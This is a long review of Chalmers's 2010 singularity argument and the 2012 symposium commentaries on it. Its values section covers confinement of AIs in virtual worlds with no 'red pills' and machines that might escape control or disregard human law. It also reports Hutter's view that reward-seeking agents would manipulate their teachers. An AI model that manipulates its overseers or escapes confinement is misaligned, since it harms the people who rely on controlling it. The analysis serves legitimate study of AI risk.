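The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two double issues of its 2012 volume to Chalmers's paper, and Awret guest-edited both. The 26 commentaries had 28 authors, including nine philosophers, eight AI researchers, a cultural theorist, a cybernetician, a mathematician and a psychologist. Chalmers answered them in a 27-page reply in the second double issue.

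Chalmers counted about twelve commentaries on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, fewer than half of the total. The others deal with how to handle one, what it would be like, consciousness, personal identity, or the idea's forerunners in theology and science fiction. The writer Damien Broderick covered the science fiction, and Chalmers noticed that very little of it contains Good's loop. The closest case he found was John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", in which people under attack from aliens design machines that design ever smarter machines, until the machines can win.

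Chalmers also sorted the commentaries by opinion. About four endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, and eleven or so leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, in that they played the idea down without quite saying that it won't happen. About seven were wholly sceptical. That makes 25, because he did not place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness. If we sort the 28 authors by profession as well, we get this:

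| Chalmers's label | Articles | Philosophers | AI researchers | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly for a singularity | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Leaning towards it or sympathetic | 11 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wholly sceptical | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Not placed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 9 | 8 | 11 |

Chalmers counted Hutter as firmly in favour and Hanson as a mild sceptic, but these labels are rough. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) thought it plausible that machines could become much more intelligent than people, but found it "unclear" whether the result would count as an intelligence explosion. According to Awret, Hanson accepted all three premises.

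Chalmers had set out his argument in steps so that sceptics would have to say which step they rejected, and he thought this had only partly worked. Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, three engaged with his arguments in detail: the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. The other four mostly expressed their doubts without addressing his premises.

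Two commentators thought the subject was a distraction. McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others matter more. He thought that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which still leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. This seems right, and the argument would hold even if the probability were much lower than 1%.

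### Understanding, bodies and culture

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, the cybernetician Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn all held that intelligence is more than information processing. Each feared that AI would lack something human intelligence depends on. Greenfield named understanding, Heylighen a body, and Nunn a culture.

According to Awret, Greenfield argued that the brain is non-computational. She granted that replacing neurons one by one makes sense as a thought experiment, but found it meaningless in reality. Heylighen argued that a brain does not simply process symbols and is inseparable from its immediate environment. He also thought that our senses, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years, cannot be successfully simulated. Nunn objected that information depends on context, which makes intelligence hard to define.

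Chalmers replied that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. If intelligence is understanding, then a good enough emulation of a brain should give us machines that understand as well as we do, an extendible method should give us machines that understand better, and those machines should be able to create others that understand better still. Engineers can also supply bodies and culture, either by putting an AI in a robot and surrounding it with other intelligent systems, or by emulating a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings.

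This answer defends premise 1 well. People acquired understanding, bodies and cultures naturally, so a critic needs to explain why machines could not have them too. Greenfield's claim that the brain is non-computational doesn't explain this, because Chalmers had already allowed that an AI need not be a computer.

But this answer raises a problem that Chalmers did not mention. The speed explosion relies on machines doing a year's thinking in a day or a minute. An AI that needs a body can learn no faster than its body moves, and an AI that needs a culture has to wait for the other members to speak. Engineers could simulate the surroundings and speed them up too, but Chalmers conceded that this might take more resources than simulating a brain alone. So Heylighen's objection does little to weaken the claim that we will have AI, but it does more to weaken the claim that AI++ will follow "soon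 after".

Heylighen suggested that a lack of values might act like a shortage of resources, causing a supposed intelligence explosion to slow down and converge. Chalmers found this intriguing but noted that Heylighen's only reason was that values require a rich environment, in which case an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem.

### Self-knowledge and complexity

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander doubted that we will build machines more intelligent than ourselves. His reasons were that anyone familiar with existing AI can see that human-level AI is far off, and that designing such a machine would require complete knowledge of ourselves and a complete cognitive psychology.

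Chalmers answered that the state of AI in 2012 might be evidence against human-level AI within years, or perhaps decades, but was little evidence against it within centuries. He also saw no reason why engineers would need complete self-knowledge. He argued that they could emulate a brain by brute force without much theory, then learn the theory by experimenting on the emulation, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike ours. Chalmers has much the stronger case, and machine learning since 2012 has strengthened it, because engineers now routinely train systems whose inner workings they cannot fully explain.

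Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long. Chalmers again relied on his generous timescale. He thought that good simulations of single brain cells, including how they connect and adapt, would probably exist before 2100. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and a third century for bodies and environments. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and did not claim they were scientific. He was a little sceptical of the suggestion, in a report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, that emulation might be possible within decades.

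Three centuries is a long time, so Plotnitsky would need to argue that some process in the brain cannot be simulated at all. Awret reports a claim of this kind, that we cannot simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. This contradicts what Chalmers said in 2010, but he did not return to the point in his reply. He probably did not need to, because a living brain keeps working despite constant random disturbance from heat. An emulation therefore only has to behave in one of the many ways the brain might have behaved.

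### Luck in evolution

Chalmers's other argument for premise 1 was that people should be able to produce what blind evolution produced. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) gave this argument the most careful treatment any of his premises received in the symposium. They were sympathetic but found that it depends on more assumptions than it appears to.

One reply began by separating two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution's success in producing intelligence shows that the problem is not too hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some method. This version needs a separate reason for optimism about engineers, since a problem that was manageable for evolution might still be extremely difficult for us. In the second, engineers run something like evolution on fast computers. This version is easier to test, because one can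 estimate how much computing it would take.

Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate as follows:

1. The world contains about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, then insects have 10²⁴ neurons between them.
2. Adding birds, mammals and other animals raises the total to perhaps 10²⁵.
3. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so to repeat their history in one year a computer would have to simulate all these neurons a billion times faster than real time.
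4. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second. A detailed one may need ten billion, and a model that abstracts from single neurons might need only a few.

In "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the evolution of nervous systems in a one-year computer run would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Multiplying out their inputs gives a low end of about 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years, so another century at that pace would bring them to about 10³¹, still short of the recalculated low end.

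A human engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the effort by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They therefore relied on the more general version of the argument, which concludes only that the problem is not too hard.

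It is unclear whether we can learn anything from our own existence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Anyone who can ask the question will find that evolution produced them, whether intelligence evolves easily or appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the disagreement with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

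- On the **self-sampling assumption**, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers there are. Heads and tails start out equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails only 1% of people are. So heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.
- The **self-indication assumption** adds that your existence is itself evidence that there are many observers. Before you look at your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Finding yourself in the first ten rooms cancels this exactly, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

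If you accept the self-indication assumption, the worry that intelligence evolved here by luck more or less disappears. If intelligence evolves easily, there are something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many beings like us, so the easy hypothesis becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Even if other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, you should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not so hard. Shulman and Bostrom recognised that many people will find this objectionable, since it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The same assumption also implies that if you give any probability to there being infinitely many observers like you, you must end up certain of it.

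On the self-sampling assumption alone, our own evolution is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because observers would find intelligent ancestors whether it was easy or hard. But intelligence in animals outside our own line of descent can still be evidence, because observers aren't guaranteed to find it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, but octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became impressively intelligent on separate branches. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without any training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

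The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, crows and humans rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve. All three inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and that single origin might have been a fluke. They also live on the same planet, which may be unusually favourable. No other branch has reached the human level, so the last step might be the hard one, although Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the first species to get there may prevent others from doing so. They concluded that the objection from luck is either wholly or moderately defused, depending on which assumption about observers is correct. They thought that even on the less favourable assumption, the evidence from evolution should raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

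Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, and he agreed that the octopus is evidence that observer effects do not undercut. Plotnitsky had also objected that evolution as a whole involves far more complexity than any single brain. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution can take a different route from natural evolution, as long as it also produces an intelligent system. Still, he decided that the two worries together raised enough doubt to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and make emulation the main support for premise 1.

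The shift to emulation makes sense, because we now have a brain to copy, however lucky we were to get one. But it also makes the next step harder, because emulation is the method that gives premise 2 the least support, as Chalmers recognised in 2010.

### Machines beyond Turing's

Bringsjord's objections come from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, but there are problems that no Turing machine can solve, such as correctly determining, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Bringsjord labelled machines of this level M2, and hypothetical machines that can do what no Turing machine can do M3. His main argument was that M2 machines can never create an M3 machine, so starting from ordinary AI will never lead to AI++. He also argued that humans are at level M3 and AI can only be at M2, so AI will never even match humans.

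One of Chalmers's two answers to Bringsjord's main argument is that intelligence does not depend on computational class. If humans are at level M2, then so are mice and apes, yet intelligence differs enormously between mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of M2, so there may be plenty of room for AI++ within it.

He also answers that an M2 machine might be able to build an M3 machine after all. The theory of computation shows only that a machine cannot do this using its own internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can copy, an AI could observe them, work out how to use them, and send a factory ordinary instructions for building the M3 machine.

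Chalmers replied that Bringsjord had not argued in his commentary for the claim that people are at level M3. Bringsjord had used arguments based on Gödel's theorem elsewhere, but Chalmers thought they failed. Chalmers added that if people are at M3, nature must contain the processes that put them there, and engineers could use those processes too.

Chalmers fairly clearly has the better argument here. If our world doesn't allow machines more powerful than Turing machines, then no brain is at M3, and the differences in intelligence that we care about all lie within M2. If it does allow them, there is no obvious reason why only brains should have that extra power.

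### Measures, trends and simulations

Dennett, Hanson and the philosopher Jesse Prinz were the three whom Chalmers called mildly sceptical. None of them denied a premise outright.

Dennett spent most of his commentary on consciousness. His one concrete objection to the argument was that any measure of intelligence we devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure at least captures something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. He added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure devised by somebody else.

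This answers the objection if it is read as an argument that the conclusion is unimportant. But Dennett's point also bears on the problem of scale in the proportionality thesis, although neither he nor Chalmers made the connection. If our scale reflects only how humans differ from one another, we have no obvious way to tell whether a machine's gains are shrinking.

Hanson agreed that we should expect vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, but he objected that this follows from simply extending historical trends, so Chalmers's argument adds little. He pointed out that IQ scores in rich countries had risen by about three points a decade for roughly a century, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect. More importantly, civilisation as a whole has become far more capable. Hanson estimated that, on many mental tasks, the gap between people today and those of a hundred thousand years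 ago is already as wide as the gap between those people and a mouse.

Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored how long large gains in intelligence take. Three IQ points a decade for 300 years adds up to 90 points, which might be enough for AI+ but is far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. Cultural and economic growth is more powerful, but by Hanson's own account it took 100,000 years to produce a gap of that size. Chalmers said Hanson gave no argument for expecting growth to do this again within centuries.

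Hanson argued that growth could speed up sharply again because it has done so twice before. By his figures, the human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and every 1,000 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. The first speed-up was a hundredfold and the second nearly seventyfold. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to two or three months. Hanson also thought that if the number of doublings in each era is roughly comparable, the next era should begin within a century or so.

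Two earlier jumps are not much to extrapolate from, and they do not show what would cause a third. The obvious candidate is machines that improve machines. If that is the cause, Hanson's trend continues only if something like Chalmers's premises are true, so the trend cannot replace those premises. Hanson has the better case on what to measure, though, because curing diseases and ending poverty depend on what a whole civilisation can do, and the intelligence of its cleverest member may matter much less.

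Prinz used Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument, on which most people like us are simulated if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us. He inferred that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already, and that we live in a simulation run by superintelligent beings. He argued that these beings would probably destroy us before we could reach AI++ and threaten them. Catastrophe is one of Chalmers's defeaters, and Prinz thought this one was predictable. He added that we might also destroy ourselves through disease, weapons or environmental damage.

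Chalmers was "not unsympathetic" to Bostrom's argument but saw a gap in Prinz's use of it. He argued that superintelligent scientists would probably run millions of simulations at once, leave them going overnight, and collect statistics at the end, without watching most of them. Since the danger of something escaping comes mainly from simulations that people observe, the simulators would have little reason to interfere with the rest.

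Neither Prinz nor Chalmers had any evidence about how simulators behave, so it is hard to put much weight on either side. The dispute doesn't affect Chalmers's argument, because he concluded only that superintelligence will come absent defeaters, and Prinz's story is about a defeater. Disease and war are defeaters too. Prinz may still be right about what to expect, since a forecast has to take defeaters into account.

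### Two other arguments for a singularity

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of nature require a singularity. He held that a universe that expands for ever leads to a contradiction in quantum mechanics, so ours must eventually collapse. The collapse, he argued, would break the second law of thermodynamics unless a very particular infinite series of events took place during it. No unintelligent process could bring these events about, and no carbon-based life could survive to do it, so he concluded that there has to be artificial intelligence.

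Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess the physics but expected most physicists to question several of the steps. He also pointed out that the conclusion does not follow even if the physics is right. Intelligent life that is neither artificial nor carbon-based would also meet the physical requirement. So would an AI of merely human intelligence, in which case there would be no intelligence explosion.

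The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that people should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research was close to bringing it about. He was referring to his own Gödel machines, a design for programs that rewrite themselves. Chalmers recommended some caution about AI researchers' bold claims for their own frameworks. The theory of Gödel machines was far ahead of any implementation, and he wanted evidence that a version capable of setting off an explosion could be practical within the next century. That was a reasonable request, though Chalmers had not provided such evidence for any other method either.

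### Speed without intelligence

Hutter agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's paper, but he thought Chalmers had avoided the question of what intelligence is, and therefore of what it would mean for intelligence to explode. He imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world whose computing power keeps growing, and considered who would notice any change.

If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the minds notice nothing, because their thoughts and everything around them keep in step. If they can observe our world, they see it slow down, while we would see them speed up until we could no longer follow what they were doing. Hutter added that efficient minds would compress their data, and that perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who cannot decode it. So a speed explosion might happen without anyone, inside or outside,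 experiencing it as an intelligence explosion.

Hutter next considered speeding up only the mind or only its environment. A faster mind in an unchanged environment has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, although having so little information may limit how much they improve. If only the environment speeds up, the mind gets more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. Hutter also considered using the extra computing power to create more minds of the same kind. Each would be as limited as before, and he did not think it obvious that a larger group is always cleverer.

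These cases bear on Chalmers's argument because in 2010 he had used the speed explosion as a fallback in case intelligence stopped growing. He agreed that a uniform speed-up might be undetectable from within, but thought the world would probably contain some slow processes for comparison. Changes in the minds' algorithms would also show up as differences in kind. He accepted that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and stipulating which to call "intelligence".

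Hutter also raised the possibility that intelligence has a maximum. He and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that always makes the best decision given unlimited computing power. No real machine can be AIXI, because nobody can compute what it would do, but real machines could get ever closer to it.

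Hutter used chess to show that whether intelligence explodes can depend on how we measure it. Searching every line to the end of the game gives perfect play. Call its intelligence 1, and suppose that after a time *t* (less than 1) we have a program whose intelligence is *t*. The programs then approach perfection without an explosion. But if we measure the same programs' intelligence as 1/(1 − *t*), it goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Hutter did not think this would be a real explosion. He found the original scale more natural, and on that scale a program that scores 0.001 more is only a tiny bit better.

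This problem of scale also affects Chalmers's formal argument, and Hutter answered it much as Chalmers had, by preferring the scale that fits our idea of intelligence. But he was unsure of his answer, because among agents that are all close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, much as a split second decides a race. A small difference in score would then have a huge effect.

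The most important question for us is how close humans already are to the maximum possible intelligence. If we are close, much faster machines would be more capable than we are, but we could still understand them by recording what they did and following it in slow motion. Hutter doubted that we are close but could not rule it out. He extrapolated from worms to dogs to humans and thought that much more intelligent machines were plausible.

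He also took AIXI seriously because he expected competition to push software minds towards it. In a society of competing software minds, those that acquire the most computing power will spread. AIXI has an exact definition, so mathematicians could prove things about such a society in advance, for example whether its members would manipulate their teachers to get more reward (he thought they probably would). The suggestion is ingenious, but it assumes that limited machines resemble an ideal agent with unlimited resources.

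### Shrinking gains

McDermott came closest to identifying the argument's weak point. He saw little reason to believe that AI++ is possible, and he objected that the reasoning behind premise 3 is unsound because exponentially shrinking gains add up to a finite total.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the stipulation that every gain is at least δ. Chalmers is right about the argument as stated, but one can still doubt that each machine will be able to build a successor that is better by δ. Chalmers admitted this and said that McDermott's formal point gave no reason for the doubt. That is true, but the 2010 paper gave only modest reasons against the doubt.

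McDermott also argued that no method of making AI is extendible without limit. According to Awret, he thought hardware breakthroughs were too discontinuous and unpredictable to count on, and he doubted that direct programming, machine learning or artificial evolution could be extended reliably. Chalmers answered that only premise 2, the step from AI to AI+, depends on extendibility, and it requires only a limited amount. Beyond that point he expected more intelligent machines to think of new and better methods, and he did not assume that any one method would work throughout.

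One form of McDermott's argument used a conjecture in computer science, that P ≠ NP. Roughly, it holds that there are problems whose solutions are quick to check but which no method can always solve quickly. McDermott argued that if the conjecture is true, there are no extendible methods. He assumed that each improved program must quickly solve all the problems in one of these difficult classes, up to an ever larger size. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute replied that an intelligence explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve those problems quickly either. They sent McDermott their reply, and one of them reported that McDermott agreed with it.

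Some of the confusion may be the journal's fault. It printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary after a miscommunication between him and the editors, and McDermott put a corrected version on his Yale website.

McDermott did not think humans are the most intelligent beings possible. He said it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest. Chalmers repeated his view from 2010 that evolution is unlikely to have come close to the highest possible level, adding that the space of possible computations is vast. That is a good reason to think higher levels exist, but it doesn't show that a machine at one level could build a machine at the next, or that the steps would be quick.

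Chalmers then argued that even if we are already close to the best possible algorithms, a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would still be many levels beyond us. He wrote that if the difference were not as great as that between a human and a mouse, it would be at least as great as that between a human and a dog.

This argument is less convincing than it looks. To do five years' work in a second, a team would have to think about 160 million times as fast as people do. But as Hutter pointed out in the same symposium, humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, so speed would not obviously produce that sort of gap in intelligence. The Manhattan Project also had to build enormous plants to make its uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have sped up physical steps such as the setting of concrete. Very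 fast machines might still change the world completely, and Chalmers claimed only that the result would be "quite close to a singularity".

The superteacher parody raises the same question as McDermott's argument about shrinking gains. Chalmers noted that believers in an intelligence explosion could reply that designing AI differs from teaching. The clearest difference is that a designer can give a machine more memory, faster chips or a new architecture, while a teacher cannot give a pupil a bigger brain. This removes one cause of diminishing returns. But the other doubt about superteachers also applies to machines, because an engineer who is 10% better may build a machine that is only 2% better at engineering.

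Aleksander seems to have made a very similar argument. According to Awret, he argued that designing a machine that can design as well as we do is much harder than Chalmers imagined, and that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. This directly contradicts the proportionality thesis. In his reply, Chalmers addressed Aleksander's points about how far off human-level AI is and whether its designers need complete self-knowledge, but not this objection.

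In his reply to McDermott, though, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue. He thought judging it would take careful thought about which minds are possible and how easily a designer can get from one to another. Because these questions are so difficult, he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and he found it "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on them.

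## Values, consciousness and uploading in the paper and the replies

More than half of Chalmers's 2010 paper is about what would follow if his argument for an intelligence explosion is right. He asked which values the machines should have, whether a person who moved from a brain to a computer would still be conscious, and whether that person would have survived the move. Nine of the 2012 commentaries dealt mainly with these questions.

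### Which values the machines should have

Chalmers left open whether an intelligence explosion would be good. He pointed out that an outcome can be bad for us and still good from a neutral standpoint. If machines replaced humanity, we would lose everything, but someone who thinks the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity could argue the world had improved.

One cautious option is to build machines with no goals of their own, which only answer questions or carry out set tasks. Chalmers thought this might be a useful but unstable first step, because somebody would eventually make AIs with minds like ours, if only by emulating brains. He assumed in the rest of his discussion that the machines would have values of some kind.

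Chalmers compared human-based AI with other kinds. Human-based AI starts from a person, either by enhancing a brain or by emulating one. It should share that person's basic values, although some of its other values might drift. For example, an emulation with an ordinary wish to survive might care more about emulations than the rest of us do. Human values have faults, but Chalmers thought that we at least understand them, and he recommended trying human-based AI first. This may be less reassuring than it sounds, because what we know about human faults comes from people with fairly similar abilities, and nobody has seen what an ordinary person would do with superhuman ones.

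Chalmers doubted that anyone could hold back all other AI research, so he also considered machines that people design from scratch. We would want such a machine to value our survival and well-being, to obey us, and to care about things like science, peace and justice. Its designers could give it the goal of fulfilling human values, but then it might change our values to make them easier to fulfil. Or they could make it value the same things we do, but then it might compete with us for them. Chalmers thought we could not expect to survive in the long run if a powerful machine valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence.

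Designers have the most control if they program a machine directly, because they can specify its goals. With machine learning or artificial evolution, they can only reward or select the behaviour they want. Chalmers worried most about artificial evolution, since creatures that evolved to reproduce are unlikely to defer to another species. Giving the first machine good values also guarantees little, because each machine has to pass its values on to its successor. He imagined a crisis in which saving the world requires a more powerful machine immediately, leaving no time to get its values right. Yudkowsky had called for machines that come with a proof that they, and everything they create, will always have benign values. Chalmers thought it optimistic to expect AI to be built this way, but considered it an ideal worth aiming for.

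All of this assumes that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have whatever values its makers gave it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume similarly held that a perfectly rational being could want anything. But Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

If Kant was right that morality follows from rationality, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, then an intelligence explosion should also produce a morality explosion. Chalmers noted that later machines might then reject the values we gave them as irrational, which would make them harder to control, but they might also have better values than ours.

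There are several reasons to doubt the optimistic conclusion. A machine might be intelligent without being rational. Kant might have meant a kind of rationality that includes morality, which an intelligent machine need not have. Or his claim that rationality brings morality might be false. Chalmers added that if all these doubts fail, we can "presumably" expect the machines to be benign. But he had already allowed that replacing humanity with something better might be good from a neutral standpoint. A perfectly moral machine might agree, so even a Kantian has some reason to worry.

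Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He also warned that people who write about AI tend to assume a Humean design, in which a machine's goals are separate from its reasoning about facts and about how to reach those goals. Such designs are certainly possible, but he did not think it obvious that every AI would have one, or that humans do.

It seems sensible to act as if Hume was right, because careless choices about a machine's values could be disastrous if he was. If Kant was right instead, careful choices would do little harm, since a sufficiently intelligent machine would correct them anyway.

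### Going slowly

Chalmers summed up his advice in seven maxims:

1. Make human-based AI first, if possible.
2. Otherwise, give the machines human-friendly values.
3. Make the first AIs averse to creating successors.
4. Go slowly.
5. Create AI in virtual worlds.
6. Allow no "red pills", meaning ways out of the virtual world (the phrase comes from the film *The Matrix*).
7. Minimise the information that goes in.

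The aversion to creating successors is meant to produce what Chalmers called a cautious intelligence explosion. Every generation of machines would have this aversion, so people could study each one before deciding whether to make the next. The maxims about virtual worlds come from his idea of a "leakproof" singularity, in which people observe the first AIs inside a simulated world before giving them any access to ours. He concluded that full confinement is unattainable, but thought imperfect confinement would still be safer than giving the first AIs bodies.

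Chalmers acknowledged that financial, intellectual or military competition might lead people to ignore constraints like these. A cautious project also has no obvious way to stop a reckless one from overtaking it.

In his 2012 commentary *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with surveillance powers, that would prevent anyone from setting off an intelligence explosion. It might do so permanently, or only until people understood how to bring one about safely. Goertzel presented this as one way a motivational defeater, the kind of defeater Chalmers thought most likely, might arise. In an earlier post, he had said that such a machine was probably feasible, though this was not entirely clear.

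Chalmers thought the idea of an AI Nanny deserved serious consideration, but he argued that one would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it would also need the right goals and the power to police the world. By the time anyone has built a Nanny, somebody else will probably have a more intelligent ordinary AI, and the Nanny will be obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any rival might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could still ruin it.

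How bad this problem is depends on how far ahead the Nanny's builders are. With a lead of several years, they would have time for the extra work. But they could also use that time to make their ordinary AI safer, and the Nanny would then be useful mainly for dealing with everyone else.

Building a safe Nanny might also require solving the problem it is supposed to postpone. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that the programmers of a safe Nanny would first have to solve most or all of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. That may be too strong, since a machine with one limited task may need less understanding of human values than one that runs everything. But a Nanny needs enough power to overrule any government or company, so mistakes in its goals would be very hard to undo.

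### Hanson on contracts

Hanson thought Chalmers put too much weight on values. In a 2009 post that Chalmers cites, Hanson argued that it matters more that machines obey the law than that they share our values. Chalmers replied in a footnote that machines far more powerful than us, with quite different values, would have little reason to obey our laws. He added that their own laws might protect us no better than our laws protect ants.

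Hanson's (2012) symposium paper, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, compared the conflict between people and machines with the conflict between generations. Each generation grows old and has to live among younger people who are more capable, may not share its values, and could take its property if they chose. Societies already have ways of managing this, and Hanson thought we should extend them to machines. In a blog post summarising his proposal, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he called for strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could save for their later years and cheaply pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties.

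Chalmers raised two objections, both based on the difference in power between people and machines. People may have too little to offer for machines to benefit from staying loyal, and machines may have no reason to respect a human legal system. He pointed out that invading societies have often treated indigenous people badly even though both sides were human and shared many values. He concluded that Hanson's approach works only if the machines' values are similar enough to ours, so it cannot replace work on the machines' values.

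Hanson's best answer, in the same blog post, is to recommend that machines keep the peace among themselves through the same or similar institutions that keep the peace between them and us. If the machines relied on property and contract law in dealing with one another, any machine that robbed humans would be undermining rules that protected it too, so even a selfish machine would have a reason to leave us alone. But human societies have often given secure property rights to some people and none to others, so the machines would need a reason not to exclude humans.

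In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, the legal scholar argues that treating AI systems purely as property probably increases the risk of catastrophe. He suggests giving sufficiently capable systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Hanson wanted the law to protect people from machines, and Salib wants it to protect machines as well, for the sake of human safety. Both approaches are most promising while the machines still have something to gain by dealing with us, and Chalmers's doubt was about what happens after that.

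### Would an upload be conscious?

Chalmers saw four possible outcomes for people in a world with superintelligent machines. They might become extinct, live apart from the machines, live among them as inferiors, or become superintelligent themselves. He preferred the last. Since brains are slow, he thought it would eventually require uploading, which means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

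One method of uploading is to freeze a brain, cut it into thin layers, record how the neurons connect, and load the result into a simulation. A more gradual method uses tiny devices inside a living brain. Each device attaches to a neuron, learns to reproduce what the neuron does, takes over its function and moves on to the next, until no neurons are left. A third method is to scan the brain in fine detail without harming it, although no technology expected soon could do this.

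Greenfield objected in her commentary that neurons constantly adapt, so they are not fixed components. Chalmers answered that a simulation can include the chemistry that makes them adapt, which takes much more detail but raises no new problem in principle.

Whether machines have experiences matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to upload, although the argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on it. If the upload has no experiences, nobody is left to enjoy the result, however well the program imitates the person.

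Some philosophers, including Searle and Block, are sympathetic to the view that consciousness is essentially biological. Functionalists think it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers sided with the functionalists. He admitted that nobody has any idea how silicon could be conscious, but added that the same is true of neurons.

His main argument for functionalism about consciousness uses a case of gradual uploading, in which artificial devices replace a person's neurons until the whole brain is artificial. Each device produces exactly the same outputs as the neuron it replaces, so the rest of the brain receives the same signals and the person speaks and behaves exactly as they otherwise would have. If the final system is not conscious, consciousness must have disappeared during the process, either suddenly or gradually.

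Suppose consciousness disappeared suddenly when one component was replaced. We could then replace that component in ten smaller pieces. Either consciousness would fade over several pieces, or it would vanish with one of them, and we could divide that piece again. Repeating this leads either to a case of fading or to a single neuron (or part of one) that makes the difference between full consciousness and none. Chalmers found the second outcome extremely unlikely.

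If consciousness instead faded, a person halfway through might see only in black and white, or hear nothing, while still describing the colours of a sunset in detail and probably believing what they said. They would be conscious and reasoning perfectly well, yet wildly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers thought this implausible too, and concluded that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

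The argument is strong but not conclusive. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when some people with brain damage deny that they are blind. But those people bump into things and their brains are clearly damaged, whereas a partly uploaded person would function normally. Someone who thinks that consciousness is biological has to accept that this person is still mistaken about their own experience, which is odd, though perhaps no odder than much else about consciousness. The argument also assumes that a device can copy everything relevant that a neuron does, which Penrose, for example, would doubt if the device were an ordinary computer.

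Chalmers predicted that few people would go on doubting that someone with a partly artificial brain could be conscious once they had friends and relatives with such brains who behaved normally. He is probably right, but their behaviour would be no evidence of consciousness, because the devices would be designed to make them behave normally whether or not they were conscious.

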